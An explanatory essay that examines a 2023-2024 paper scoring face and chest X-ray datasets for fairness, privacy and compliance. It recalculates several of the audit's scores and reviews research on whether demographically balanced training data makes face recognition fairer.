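# Responsible machine learning datasets: the fairness, privacy and compliance audit by Mayank Vatsa and coauthors

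## What the paper proposes and how it scores a dataset

In machine learning, a program called a model learns a task from examples instead of following written rules. The examples form a dataset. A face recognition model learns from photographs of faces, usually with labels (annotations) that give a name, an age or some other fact about each person. Faults in the photographs or labels can carry over into the model. For instance, if a dataset contains few dark-skinned women, the model may make mistakes more often on them.

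Researchers have mostly looked for such faults in the finished model. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) reports that the programs made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but had error rates as high as 33% for darker-skinned women. Such a test shows that a model fails some people, but not where the training photographs came from or whether the people in them had consented.

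*About Face* (Raji and Fried, 2021) surveyed 133 face datasets created between 1976 and 2019. The early ones came largely from photo shoots, whose organisers often recorded the consent of the people they photographed. These shoots were expensive. The US government spent $6.5 million on FERET, a 1990s dataset that grew to cover 1,199 people. Labeled Faces in the Wild, released in 2007, was the first face dataset gathered from the web and had more than 13,000 photographs. After 2014, when large neural networks began to match faces about as well as people do, the average new dataset held 2.6 million images, compared with about 11,000 in the decade or so after FERET. Raji and Fried write that at that scale it became "unmanageable" to obtain consent or even to record which groups of people a dataset contained.

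*Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) found that the best-known face-recognition training sets of the late 2010s consisted mostly of celebrity pictures scraped from the internet, and found no case in which the makers had sought informed consent. Some makers relied on Creative Commons licences, under which a copyright holder lets others reuse a photograph. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that people in computer vision often assume such a licence also settles consent and ethics, although the copyright holder is frequently not the person in the picture. Practice has improved only in places. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) compared their own consent-based dataset with 27 others that researchers had used to test for bias. Most of the 27 consisted of scraped images or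 derived from datasets that did. Only four of the 27 mentioned consent, and the makers of seven had withdrawn them.

### The authors and what they built on

*On Responsible Machine Learning Datasets with Fairness, Privacy, and Regulatory Norms* (2023) proposed checking a dataset before any model exists and expressing the result in numbers. Surbhi Mittal, Kartik Thakral, Richa Singh and Mayank Vatsa of the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Jodhpur wrote it with Tamar Glaser, Cristian Canton Ferrer and Tal Hassner of Meta. Singh and Vatsa are professors who specialise in biometrics, the identification of people by bodily features such as the face. Vatsa's IIT Jodhpur profile lists contributions to the standards for Aadhaar, India's national identity system, and to a government policy on responsible AI.

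The authors posted their preprint in October 2023 and revised it in August 2024. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a peer-reviewed version, *On responsible machine learning datasets emphasizing fairness, privacy and regulatory norms* (2024), the same month. The scoring rules below come from the revised preprint. The authors applied them to 52 face datasets and eight chest X-ray datasets and found problems in all of them.

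Mittal and colleagues modeled their framework mainly on the datasheet, an idea Gebru and colleagues had borrowed from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In a datasheet for a dataset, the makers answer a long series of questions about why they created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, what others should and should not use it for, and who will distribute and maintain it. Mittal and colleagues also drew on work about consent in large image collections and bias in face datasets, but they knew of no earlier framework that gave training data a numerical score for trustworthiness.

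Problems with existing dataset documentation gave a reason to want a numerical score. Datasheets are popular with researchers, and *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) counts more than 2,000 citations, but it also cites studies that found machine learning documentation inconsistent and incomplete. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) examined datasets on several public repositories and found that 2% described uses to avoid and 30% gave a way to contact the owner. In *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) complain that datasheets consist of open-ended questions with no standard for judging the answers, that dataset users seldom read them, and that the main computer vision conferences neither require nor promote them. They propose their own scoring scheme, so they are hardly neutral, but reading the datasheet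 questions confirms that they are open-ended.

After trying out their datasheet questions with product teams at two technology companies, Gebru and colleagues reworded them to discourage yes/no answers. They warned that a datasheet is neither a checklist nor proof of what a dataset contains. On the advice of outside lawyers, they also replaced direct questions about regulatory compliance with requests for relevant facts, so that dataset makers would not have to make legal judgments. Mittal and colleagues' scheme, by contrast, produces separate scores for fairness, privacy and compliance, one of which is based entirely on yes/no answers.

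### The fairness score

The fairness score, F, runs from 0 to 5. It depends on which groups of people a dataset contains, how evenly it represents them and who supplied the labels. Mittal and colleagues consider four characteristics, each with a fixed list of subgroups:

| Characteristic | Subgroups on the list | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | male, female, other | 3 |
| Skin tone | types I to VI on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin from light to dark | 6 |
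| Ethnicity | White/Caucasian, Black/African, Southeast Asian, East Asian, Indian, Hispanic/Latino, Middle Eastern, mixed-race, other | 9 |
| Age | four bands up to the age of 20 (the youngest covers ages 0 to 3), one for each decade from 21 to 70, and one for everybody older | 10 |

The ethnic groups follow FairFace, a face dataset designed for racial balance, plus a mixed-race category. The age bands come from AgeDB, another face dataset.

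For each characteristic the authors calculate two quantities. Inclusivity, r, is the number of subgroups present in the dataset divided by the number on the list, so a dataset with men and women but nobody recorded as "other" has an inclusivity of 2/3 for sex. Diversity, v, describes how evenly the dataset is spread over the subgroups it does contain. It uses Shannon entropy, a measure from information theory. If p is the share of the dataset that belongs to a subgroup, and k is the number of subgroups present, then

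v = −Σ p ln p / ln k

where the sum runs over the subgroups present. The entropy on top of the fraction is zero when everyone belongs to one subgroup and reaches its largest value, ln k, when all k subgroups are the same size. Dividing by ln k therefore puts v between 0 and 1. The shares are shares of images, or of people where the number of images is unknown, which means that a dataset with a few women photographed very often can come out as balanced.

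The fairness score multiplies the two quantities for each characteristic, adds up the four products, and then adds a label score, l:

F = Σ (r × v) + l

One version of the preprint has 1 − v instead of v in this formula and omits the division by ln k. Only the form given here fits the paper's explanation in words, in which the two quantities are multiplied and a perfectly balanced dataset has a diversity of 1.

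Each product and the label score can be at most 1, so the maximum is 5. A dataset that reached it would not resemble any ordinary population, because it would need equal numbers of images in all ten age bands, including infants, and a third of its images would have to show people recorded as neither male nor female. Mittal and colleagues call balance a simplifying assumption and accept that a balanced dataset may not be ideal in many cases. A characteristic adds nothing to F if it is unlabelled, however varied the faces are, or if it has only one subgroup. A dataset of only Indian faces therefore gets no credit for ethnicity, even if it serves its purpose well.

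Multiplying r by v can also, oddly, lower the score when a dataset includes a very small additional subgroup. A dataset split evenly between men and women gets 0.67 for sex. If one person in a thousand is recorded as "other", the score drops to about 0.64, because the dataset now has three subgroups and one is nearly empty. At one person in a hundred, it rises to 0.68. These differences are small compared with the maximum of 5, but they are a reason not to give much weight to the second decimal place.

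The label score, l, depends on where the demographic labels came from. It is 1 if the people in the dataset described themselves, 0.67 if a classifier (a model that sorts images into categories) produced the labels, and 0.33 if human annotators judged by looking at the pictures. A dataset that mixes methods gets the average of the values that apply. A medical dataset instead gets 1 if a medical professional supplied or checked the annotations, and 0 otherwise.

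Few would dispute ranking self-description highest. Xiang and colleagues argue that guessing race or gender from a photograph can entrench stereotypes and undermines any analysis that relies on the guesses. Ranking classifiers above human annotators is more surprising. Mittal and colleagues do so because a trained classifier labels consistently where people may not, and because earlier research found machine-generated labels more reliable for training neural networks. They cite three works for this finding. One is a 2013 paper on pseudo-labels, a technique in which a model learns from its own predictions, and the other two, both co-written by Hassner, deal with modelling the shape and expression of faces. These are weak support for a claim about sex, age and ethnicity. A consistent classifier can also be inaccurate, and if it regularly misjudges the age of one group, its errors will not cancel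 out. Mittal and colleagues acknowledge that views of reliability may differ with the task and the data.

### The privacy and compliance scores

The privacy score, P, starts at 6 and loses a point for each of six kinds of revealing annotation that the authors found when they went through a dataset by hand:

- names;
- sensitive or protected attributes, such as gender, race, sexual orientation or a person's past record;
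- accessories, such as hats and sunglasses, a category that also takes in details like a five o'clock shadow;
- critical objects that give away who someone is, such as a credit card or a signature;
- location, whether as coordinates or as a recognisable landmark in the background;
- medical conditions.

A dataset loses one point for recording sensitive attributes, whether it records one or several, for one person or a million. The deduction for recording names is no larger than the deduction for recording hats, although Mittal and colleagues consider names potentially the most revealing annotation. A dataset loses no points for including faces.

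Sex and ethnicity count as sensitive attributes here, and a dataset without labels for them earns no points for those characteristics in the fairness score. Such labels make it possible to check a dataset for fairness, but they also expose sensitive information about the people they describe. The authors call this conflict the fairness-privacy paradox.

The compliance score, R, ranges from 0 to 3. A dataset gets one point if an institution approved it, as a university's review board does for research on human beings, one if the people shown consented to the collection of their data, and one if they can have their data removed or corrected. The consent and removal criteria come from data protection law, chiefly the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation.

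Mittal and colleagues looked for the answers in the paper that introduced each dataset, its web page and its GitHub repository. They counted anything these sources did not explicitly mention as a no. A zero for consent can therefore mean that the makers never asked for it, or that they asked and did not record it. The authors concede that collecting data without consent is not always unlawful. American health privacy rules, for example, do not restrict the sharing of de-identified health data. They kept consent as a yes/no question because they had no subtler test.

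To combine the scores, the authors divide each by its maximum and take the mean:

overall average = (F/5 + P/6 + R/3) / 3

Vatsa and coauthors call the result a "weighted average", though the three parts have equal weight. Because the parts have different maximum scores, a point of fairness adds 0.067 to the overall average, a point of privacy adds 0.056, and a yes on compliance adds 0.111, as much as removing two kinds of revealing annotation.

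### A worked example

Suppose a team has assembled a face dataset from the web. Men appear in 70% of the images and women in 30%, and the images are split equally among four of the nine ethnic groups. Paid annotators labeled gender and ethnicity by looking at the pictures. The dataset has no labels for age or skin tone, and no names or other revealing annotations. The team did not seek institutional approval or consent, and it offers no way to have a picture removed.

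For sex, two of three subgroups are present, so r = 0.667. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.611, and dividing by ln 2 = 0.693 gives v = 0.881. The product is 0.59. For ethnicity r is 4/9, or 0.44, and because the four groups are equal in size v is 1, so the product is 0.44. Age and skin tone contribute nothing. Annotators' labels are worth 0.33, which brings the fairness score to

F = 0.59 + 0.44 + 0.33 = 1.36

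The dataset has one of the six kinds of revealing annotation (sensitive attributes), so P = 5. All three compliance answers are no, so R = 0. The overall average is (1.36/5 + 5/6 + 0/3) / 3, or about 0.37.

Most of that 0.37 comes from privacy, even though the dataset's makers took people's photographs without asking. If the team deleted both sets of labels, P would rise to 6, F would fall to 0, and the average would fall only to 0.33. If it kept the labels, obtained approval and consent, and set up a removal procedure, the average would rise to 0.70 without a change to any image. Asking people to state their own sex and ethnicity would make the labels far more trustworthy but add less than 0.05 to the average.

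### The claim behind the scores

Mittal and colleagues argue that responsible datasets lead to responsible AI systems, because models learn patterns from data and may pick up its flaws. This gives good reason to think that bad data can spoil a model, but less reason to think that good data will produce a fair one. Developers can use the same dataset for different tasks and with different training methods, and people can use the finished model in ways its makers never considered.

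The claim also depends on whether the scores identify the datasets that deserve to be called responsible. The audit alone cannot show this, because it does not compare models trained on the datasets. The authors rely on two earlier studies for the link between balanced data and fairer performance, and they acknowledge that balance does not guarantee equal performance. A test of the claim would check whether models trained on datasets with a higher F make errors more evenly across groups, and whether people in datasets with a higher P are harder to identify.

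## What the audit of 60 datasets found, and whether its numbers hold up

### How the authors chose and scored the datasets

Mittal and colleagues audited only datasets about people, because current data protection rules concern people. They left out datasets whose makers had withdrawn them, datasets with fewer than 100 images, and datasets they could not download or obtain on request. That left 52 face datasets and eight chest X-ray datasets.

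Vatsa and his coauthors describe how they selected the datasets inconsistently. In one place they say they started from 100 datasets, and in another from more than 120 face datasets and about 20 X-ray datasets. They also report dropping face datasets older than 2010, but five of the 52 face datasets they kept date from 2006 to 2009. These slips matter less than their decision to leave out withdrawn datasets. Any dataset withdrawn over complaints about consent or privacy would probably have scored badly, so the sample may look better than the field as a whole.

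Vatsa and coauthors scored the datasets by hand. Their tables give only the three totals for each dataset, so a reader cannot see which compliance questions got a yes or which annotations lost the dataset a point. For example, Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW), a set of 20,000 photographs for testing face recognition, has one unexplained compliance point. Robinson, Livitz and colleagues (2020) write in *Face Recognition* that they took all its pictures from VGGFace2, a collection of web photographs that has no compliance points in the audit. They also mention an ethics certificate, but it was for a survey in which 120 volunteers judged whether two pictures showed the same person. If the point came from that certificate, it has nothing to do with the people in the dataset.

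### The scores

The mean fairness score was 0.96 out of 5, with averages of 0.90 for the face datasets and 1.34 for the X-ray datasets. The mean compliance score was 0.58 out of 3. Mittal and colleagues report that 91% of the datasets scored 2 or less on fairness and 89% scored 0 or 1 on compliance. The rows for the 52 face datasets give nearly the same shares, with 48 datasets for fairness and 47 for compliance.

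More than half of the face datasets (27 of 52) have no compliance points, and most of those 27 consist of pictures from the web. The 36 face datasets that the authors list as collected from the web average 0.36 points for compliance, and the other 16 average 1.13.

Privacy scores are much higher, with a mean of 4.6 out of 6 for the face datasets and 3.9 for the X-rays. The authors suggest that dataset makers may have had privacy rules in mind, since these have existed for some years. But the scoring method would produce high privacy scores anyway, because a dataset starts with all its privacy points and none of the others.

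The comparison between face and X-ray datasets has a similar problem. An X-ray dataset gets a full point for professionally checked annotations, which is more than the average face dataset's entire fairness score.

The table below shows nine of the 60 datasets, ordered by overall average. The last column combines the scores in a second way, as the distance from a perfect dataset.

| Dataset | Contents | F (max. 5) | P (max. 6) | R (max. 3) | Overall average | Distance from perfect |
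|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual Conversations | videos of paid participants | 1.56 | 5 | 3 | 0.715 | 3.59 |
| IISCIFD | Indian faces | 1.06 | 5 | 2 | 0.570 | 4.19 |
| UTKFace | web photographs with sex, age and ethnicity labels | 2.71 | 5 | 1 | 0.569 | 3.20 |
| FairFace | web photographs chosen for racial balance | 2.54 | 5 | 0 | 0.447 | 4.01 |
| Montgomery County | X-rays for detecting tuberculosis | 1.42 | 4 | 1 | 0.428 | 4.57 |
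| Caltech 10K Web Faces | web photographs without demographic labels | 0.00 | 6 | 0 | 0.333 | 5.83 |
| CheXpert | 224,000 X-rays from Stanford | 1.53 | 4 | 0 | 0.324 | 5.00 |
| PPB | faces for testing programs for bias | 1.33 | 4 | 0 | 0.311 | 5.15 |
| CelebA | 200,000 celebrity photographs | 1.23 | 4 | 0 | 0.304 | 5.22 |

### How the summary measure shapes the ranking

In the overall average, one yes on compliance counts as much as 1.67 fairness points. UTKFace has the highest fairness score in the audit, 1.65 points above IISCIFD's, but IISCIFD has one more yes on compliance and so takes second place by 0.001.

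Mittal and colleagues also treated the three scores as coordinates in space and measured how far each dataset lies from a perfect one with scores of 5, 6 and 3:

distance = √((5 − F)² + (6 − P)² + (3 − R)²)

The distance uses the raw scores and squares the gaps, so a large shortfall in one score counts heavily. Most datasets fall furthest short on fairness. UTKFace is therefore closer to perfect than Casual Conversations (3.20 versus 3.59), although it has only one compliance point. That point appears to be for letting people have their pictures removed, since the paper lists UTKFace among the datasets that offer this. FairFace also overtakes IISCIFD on this distance measure.

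Caltech 10K Web Faces also ranks above PPB on one measure and below it on another. It has the higher average, 0.33 against 0.31, but PPB is clearly ahead on distance. Buolamwini and Gebru built PPB for their 2018 test of commercial programs. PPB gets 1.33 fairness points for its labels, which add 0.09 to its average, but it has lost two privacy points, which lowers the average by 0.11. Caltech's web photographs have no demographic labels, so anyone who wanted to use them to check how a program treats different groups would have to label them first.

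Vatsa and coauthors also ran a clustering program that groups datasets whose scores lie within one unit of each other. It put 32 of the 52 face datasets into a single cluster and left Casual Conversations and UTKFace outside every cluster. So for most face datasets, a middle rank reflects small differences in score.

### Casual Conversations and the authors' other datasets

Casual Conversations is the only dataset in the audit with all three compliance points. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers at Facebook, now Meta, made it. They paid 3,011 adults in five US cities to talk about everyday topics on camera, and all of them agreed to the use of their likenesses. The dataset has more than 45,000 videos of about a minute each. Participants stated their own age and gender, and eight annotators voted on each person's skin tone.

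Hazirbas and colleagues left out ethnicity labels because annotators may misjudge ethnicity and a person's apparent ethnicity may differ from their actual one. This choice lowers the dataset's fairness score in the audit by up to one point. They also acknowledged that the Fitzpatrick scale, which both they and the audit use for skin tone, has three types for white skin, two for brown and only one for black. If a dataset had equal numbers of people of each type, the audit would treat it as perfectly balanced even though half the people in it would have white skin.

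The audit's top dataset, Casual Conversations, is also of limited use for training models, though the audit's main purpose is to find responsible training data. Hazirbas and colleagues intended the dataset for evaluation, and its licence forbids training models with the labels. Some other training is possible. For example, in *Towards Measuring Fairness in Speech Recognition*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) transcribed the speech in the videos and used part of it to adjust speech recognition models.

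The auditors gave first place to Casual Conversations, a dataset that one of them, Cristian Canton Ferrer, had helped to make. They also scored at least six more of their own datasets. Richa Singh and Mayank Vatsa co-wrote the papers on DroneSURF, Disguised Faces in the Wild, the Plastic Surgery database and Injured Face v2, and Tal Hassner co-wrote the papers on Adience and YouTube Faces.

The auditors show little sign of having favoured their own datasets. The mean overall average of the 52 face datasets is 0.38. DroneSURF is above it at 0.44, but the other five range from 0.28 to 0.33, and none of them has a compliance point. Casual Conversations also ranks first because of facts that its makers documented, such as consent and payment. Still, two of the four perfect privacy scores went to datasets by Singh and Vatsa, and one of them is questionable, as explained below.

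### The change of formula

The first version of the preprint, from October 2023, has 1 − v in the fairness formula and omits the division by ln k. Taken literally, this formula penalises balanced datasets. A dataset with equal numbers of people in all ten age bands would have a v of 2.30 for age and lose 1.30 points. The August 2024 revision corrected the formula, but the scores appear to be unchanged.

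The scores may be correct, with only the formula misprinted. The figures that follow come from applying the formulas to group sizes in the dataset papers, not from Mittal and colleagues.

BFW is the simplest case. Robinson and colleagues list exactly 2,500 faces for each of eight groups, women and men who are Asian, Black, Indian or White. The dataset covers two of the three sexes and four of the nine ethnic groups on the audit's list, in equal numbers, so the corrected formula gives 2/3 + 4/9 = 1.11 before any label score. Robinson and colleagues chose the people with classifiers and then filtered them by hand. Adding the 0.67 that the audit gives for classifier labels would bring the fairness score to 1.78. The audit reports 0.67, which equals the label score with nothing added for balance.

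BUPT-Balancedface has the same problem. Wang and Deng (2019), in *Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, built it with about 7,000 celebrities in each of four ethnic groups. *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021) confirms that the groups also have roughly equal numbers of images. Ethnicity should add 0.44, but the audit's score is 0.33, the lowest label score and nothing more. (The audit's reference for this dataset, incidentally, is an unrelated paper on detecting objects in 3D.)

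Wang and Deng made a second dataset at the same time, BUPT-Globalface, with the same four groups in roughly their shares of the world's population. The audit gives it a higher score than the first, 0.36 against 0.33, although it is less balanced by design and should score lower.

For Casual Conversations, Liu and colleagues published the hours of speech from each group, which can stand in for the number of videos:

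- **Sex:** 312 hours from women, 249 from men and 0.2 from people recorded as "other". All three subgroups are present and v is 0.63, which adds 0.63.
- **Skin tone:** 22, 160, 135, 49, 89 and 118 hours for types I to VI. All six are present and v is 0.92, which adds 0.92.
- **Age:** 198, 188 and 174 hours for three broad bands. Counting these as three of the audit's ten bands adds 0.30. Narrower bands would probably add more.

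These add up to 1.85. Participants supplied the age and sex labels, and annotators supplied the skin tone labels, so the label score should be the average of 1 and 0.33, or about 0.67. That brings the total to 2.51, which is 0.95 higher than the audit's 1.56.

The next table compares the audit's scores with those from the corrected formula and from a version that uses 1 − v but still divides by ln k, which gives perfect balance a score of zero. The calculations for BUPT-Balancedface use an assumed label score, set to the lowest value.

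| Dataset | F in the audit | F with v (corrected) | F with 1 − v |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFW | 0.67 | 1.78 | 0.67 |
| BUPT-Balancedface | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Casual Conversations | 1.56 | 2.51 | 1.12 |

The version with 1 − v reproduces the scores of BFW and BUPT-Balancedface but not that of Casual Conversations. It comes closer to that score, at 1.45, if the authors gave the dataset the full label point.

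Other scores cannot have come from 1 − v. FairFace's makers aimed for racial balance, so with 1 − v its ethnicity labels would add almost nothing. Hazirbas and colleagues say that outside annotators assigned its labels, which adds 0.33. Sex and age could add at most 1 each, bringing the total to about 2.33, but the audit gives FairFace 2.54. The simplest explanation is that Vatsa and his coauthors calculated some scores with v and others with 1 − v.

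The audit's fairness score for Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), a test set with the same four ethnic groups as BUPT-Balancedface, is doubtful for a separate reason. The audit lists gender labels for RFW and gives it 1.50. *Towards Explaining Demographic Bias through the Eyes of Face Recognition Models* (2022) notes that RFW has equal numbers of people in each group but no gender labels. Without gender labels, RFW could score at most 1.44, even if it received a full point for its labels.

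The privacy scores also contain errors. A dataset loses a point if it records sex or ethnicity. The audit lists sex labels for ChokePoint, a video dataset, and ethnicity labels for Disguised Faces in the Wild, yet both have a perfect 6. The RSNA Pneumonia Challenge, an X-ray dataset, has a 5, although it has sex labels and is meant for detecting a disease. It should have lost one point for the sex labels and another for the medical information, so its score should be at most 4.

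### Which results survive

The compliance results are the audit's firmest finding and do not depend on the fairness formula. Of the 60 datasets, 31 had no record of approval, consent or a way for people to have their data removed, and only Casual Conversations had a record of all three. The authors counted missing information as a no, so these figures reflect only what was documented.

Casual Conversations' first place is also secure. Even with a fairness score of zero, its overall average would be 0.61, higher than any other dataset's printed average. With the recalculated fairness score of 2.51, its average rises to 0.78 and its distance from perfect falls to 2.68, which would put it ahead of UTKFace on both measures if UTKFace's own score is right. Second place is much less certain, because the averages of IISCIFD, UTKFace and CAFE, a set of children's faces, are within 0.003 of each other.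 Correcting a single fairness score by 0.04 could change their order.

None of the 52 face datasets could have reached a fairness score of 5 under either formula. The highest possible score was 4, because no dataset has labels for both ethnicity and skin tone, so each could earn points for at most three of the four characteristics. At least 17 have labels for one characteristic or none, so they could not score above 2.

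The mean fairness score of 0.96 and the claim that 91% of datasets score 2 or less are not reliable. The mean is probably too low, because mistakenly using 1 − v instead of v lowers the score whenever v is above 0.5. With two sexes, v is above 0.5 when the smaller group makes up more than about 11% of the dataset.

Mittal and colleagues also conclude that many datasets designed to prioritize fairness are not fair by the audit's measure. They cite DiveFace, which scored 1.66. But DiveFace has labels only for sex and ethnicity, and even BFW, which is perfectly balanced on both, would score only 1.78 under the corrected formula. Such scores are low mainly because the datasets cover few characteristics. BFW and BUPT-Balancedface scored even lower because the audit gave them no points for being balanced.

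## Whether balanced groups and fewer labels make a dataset fair and private

Even if the arithmetic were correct, the audit's scores would depend on the assumptions that balanced data produce fairer models and that people are safer when a dataset has fewer kinds of labels. Mittal and colleagues didn't train any models, but other researchers have tested the first assumption directly.

### Experiments on balance

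Mittal and colleagues cite two studies in support of balance. One of them, *Meta Balanced Network for Fair Face Recognition* (2021) by Wang, Zhang and Deng, combines balanced training data with a training method meant to even out errors between groups, so its results do not come from balance alone.

Huber, Boutros and Damer (2025), in *Frequency Matters*, trained five face recognition models that differed only in their training data. The data came from BUPT-Balancedface, which has about 300,000 images from each of four ethnic groups. They trained one model on all four groups and each of the others on three. They then tested every model on pairs of photographs from RFW, 6,000 pairs per group, where the task was to decide whether both pictures showed the same person. Half of the pairs did, so random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

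The table gives the percentage of wrong answers, calculated from the published accuracies. The last column shows how many points each training set would get for ethnicity under the audit's corrected formula.

| Training data | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Highest error ÷ lowest | Ethnicity points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 7.1 | 6.7 | 4.3 | 6.0 | 1.64 | 0.44 |
| No African faces | 19.8 | 7.7 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.86 | 0.33 |
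| No Asian faces | 7.7 | 16.0 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 3.35 | 0.33 |
| No Caucasian faces | 8.1 | 7.2 | 9.1 | 6.9 | 1.32 | 0.33 |
| No Indian faces | 8.0 | 7.3 | 4.7 | 9.8 | 2.08 | 0.33 |

Leaving a group out hurts that group. Without African faces in training, the error on African pairs nearly tripled. This supports the inclusivity part of the fairness score, which rewards a dataset for containing many groups.

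The case for equal numbers is weaker. The model trained on balanced data still made 64% more errors on African pairs than on Caucasian ones. The model trained without Caucasian faces had the most even errors, but it did worse than the balanced model on all four groups, so its result doesn't justify excluding them. The audit's formula also gives all four reduced training sets the same 0.33 points, although their error ratios range from 1.32 to 3.86, because it considers only how many groups are present and ignores which one is missing.

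The experiment by Huber and colleagues has limits. They trained one model per mix, the reduced sets had a quarter fewer images, and each group's share was either equal to the others' or zero. They also tested two ready-made models trained on CASIA-WebFace, an unbalanced dataset. Those models had error ratios of about 2.2, but they differ from the other five in network and training method as well as in data.

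Mittal and colleagues concede that one group may be harder to process than others, and that a model may need more data from that group to perform equally well on it. *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* had already reported in 2021 that models trained only on African faces were less biased than models trained on a balanced mix, and that mixes with extra African faces gave fairer results.

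Huber and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer, which found that balancing men and women in the training data does not necessarily reduce bias. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025) also says that demographic balance does not appear to be an effective way to equalise accuracy, and instead examines how brightly lit the faces of African American and Caucasian women are in photographs. Xiang and colleagues found that three widely used face recognition models were less accurate for people who use the pronouns she/her, and traced the gap to the greater variety of hairstyles in this group. They suggest making models handle changes of hairstyle better rather than collecting more pictures of people in this group.

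Group labels may also be too coarse. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) argues that a model learns more from some images in a group than from others, so equal counts may not give the fairest result. It replaces the categories with continuous labels, which show that its data were less balanced than the categories suggested.

Some evidence favours balance. According to *D3G* (2025), FairFace's creators found that a classifier trained on their racially balanced dataset was similarly accurate across groups and stayed accurate on new datasets with more non-White faces. That classifier predicts race, sex and age rather than recognising individuals. For recognition, researchers now tend to treat balance as a starting point. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026), for instance, trains on BUPT-Balancedface and still adds a method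 to reduce bias.

These findings do not carry over directly to chest X-rays, where models detect disease rather than identify people. The eight X-ray datasets in the audit list patients' sex and age but not their ethnicity. A hospital could use them to check whether a model misses disease more often in women than in men, but not whether it does so more often in Black patients than in White patients.

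### Balance for a particular purpose

A single formula for balance also assumes that diversity means the same thing for every dataset. In *Position*, Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose makers presented them as more diverse, and found that the makers of only 52.9% explicitly justified the need for diverse data. Some makers assumed that a larger dataset was automatically more diverse.

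Zhao and colleagues recommend measurement theory, an approach from the social sciences. A researcher first defines the abstract idea, then chooses something observable to measure, then checks whether the measurement is reliable and captures the idea. One of their good examples is a dataset whose makers had noticed that image classifiers did worse on pictures from outside America and Europe. The makers defined diversity as geographical diversity and employed photographers in 63 countries. Zhao and colleagues also warn against mistaking a number for the thing it stands for, as people do when they equate intelligence with an IQ score.

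Mittal and colleagues define diversity the same way for every dataset, whatever its purpose, while Zhao and colleagues advise choosing the characteristics that matter most for the task.

Vatsa has described a case that the formula handles badly. According to The Week's *Responsible AI Researchers put forth framework to assess datasets 'responsibility' in project*, he told the news agency PTI in November 2024 that for a face recognition system in India he would prioritise datasets that reflect the facial features and skin tones found there. The experiment by Huber and colleagues gives this approach some support, since leaving Indian faces out of the training data raised the error on Indian pairs from 6.0% to 9.8%.

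Now suppose a developer follows this advice and collects only Indian faces. The dataset fills one of nine ethnic groups, so r is 1/9. The formula for diversity then breaks down:

v = −(1 × ln 1) / ln 1 = 0/0

The dataset scores 0 for ethnicity if an auditor sets v to 0, and 0.11 if the auditor sets v to 1 because a single group is trivially even. A dataset with equal numbers of faces from all nine groups would score 1, although only one face in nine would be Indian.

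A dataset also earns nothing for including people from different parts of India. IISCIFD labels people as North Indian or South Indian, but the audit puts both in one category. An Indian dataset could earn up to a full point for skin tone labels, but to get the full point it would need as many people with the palest skin type as with any other.

A better score for this purpose would compare the dataset with the people the system will be used on. The audit's formula allows no target other than equality. Some researchers already build datasets for one country. *UFPR-PEs* (2026), for example, introduces a set of Brazilian faces for testing recognition models. The people pictured declared their own race or colour.

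### What a face reveals without labels

Mittal and colleagues define a privacy leak as an exposure of personal data that may compromise someone's identity. A photograph of a face can compromise someone's identity without any label, but including one does not lower a dataset's privacy score.

The balanced model in the experiment by Huber and colleagues judged correctly whether two photographs showed the same person in 94% of pairs, using the pictures alone. To name someone, a searcher also needs a photograph with a name attached, and finding it among what may be millions of others is much harder than judging one pair. But many people have such photographs online, and most of the audited face datasets consist of pictures from the web. Caltech 10K Web Faces has a perfect privacy score, although an ordinary image search might lead from one of its pictures back to a page that names the person.

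Xiang and colleagues gathered some evidence on this while making the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Sony AI released in November 2025. It has 10,318 images of 1,981 adults from 81 countries and areas, all of whom gave informed consent. The team paid people to submit pictures of themselves and worried that some had sent pictures of strangers. An automated search found pictures of 70 participants on the web, and the team removed them from the dataset. After further exclusions, the team picked 400 of the remaining 2,017 participants at random, searched for them by hand and found another 14, or 3.5%. The searchers looked for copies of the pictures and for clues such as recognisable places. They did not use face recognition, which might have found more people. Finding a copy online also does not always reveal the person's name.

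FHIBE's makers removed names and email addresses, and users must promise not to identify anyone. But Hutiri and Hoag (2025) write in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that they cannot guarantee anonymity, because the images themselves are personally identifiable information.

Labels can also reveal more in combination than separately. Mittal and colleagues mention but do not use k-anonymity, a standard measure that requires each person to share their recorded characteristics with at least k − 1 others. It matters for a dataset like FHIBE, which pronouns, age group, ancestry and skin tone together divide into 1,234 groups. The median group has nine images and the smallest has one. The main participants supplied about six images each, so many groups probably contain only one or two people. Anyone who knew these four facts about a participant could often narrow the search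 to a few images. The audit would deduct a single point for all four labels together.

### The fairness-privacy paradox and three remedies

Deleting labels would reduce this risk but make unfairness harder to detect, a conflict known as the fairness-privacy paradox. Xiang and colleagues could trace recognition errors to hairstyles only because FHIBE has labels for pronouns and hairstyles. Mittal and colleagues discuss three ways to ease the conflict but consider none of them a solution.

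Dataset makers can state how many women or older people a dataset contains without labelling each image. The fairness formula needs only these totals, so in principle a dataset could earn points for balance without exposing anyone's sex or age. But a tester who does not know which images show women cannot work out a model's error rate for women. FHIBE publishes only totals for its most sensitive information, including disability, pregnancy, height and weight. This protects the participants but prevents outsiders from using the dataset's labels to check whether a model works less well for disabled people.

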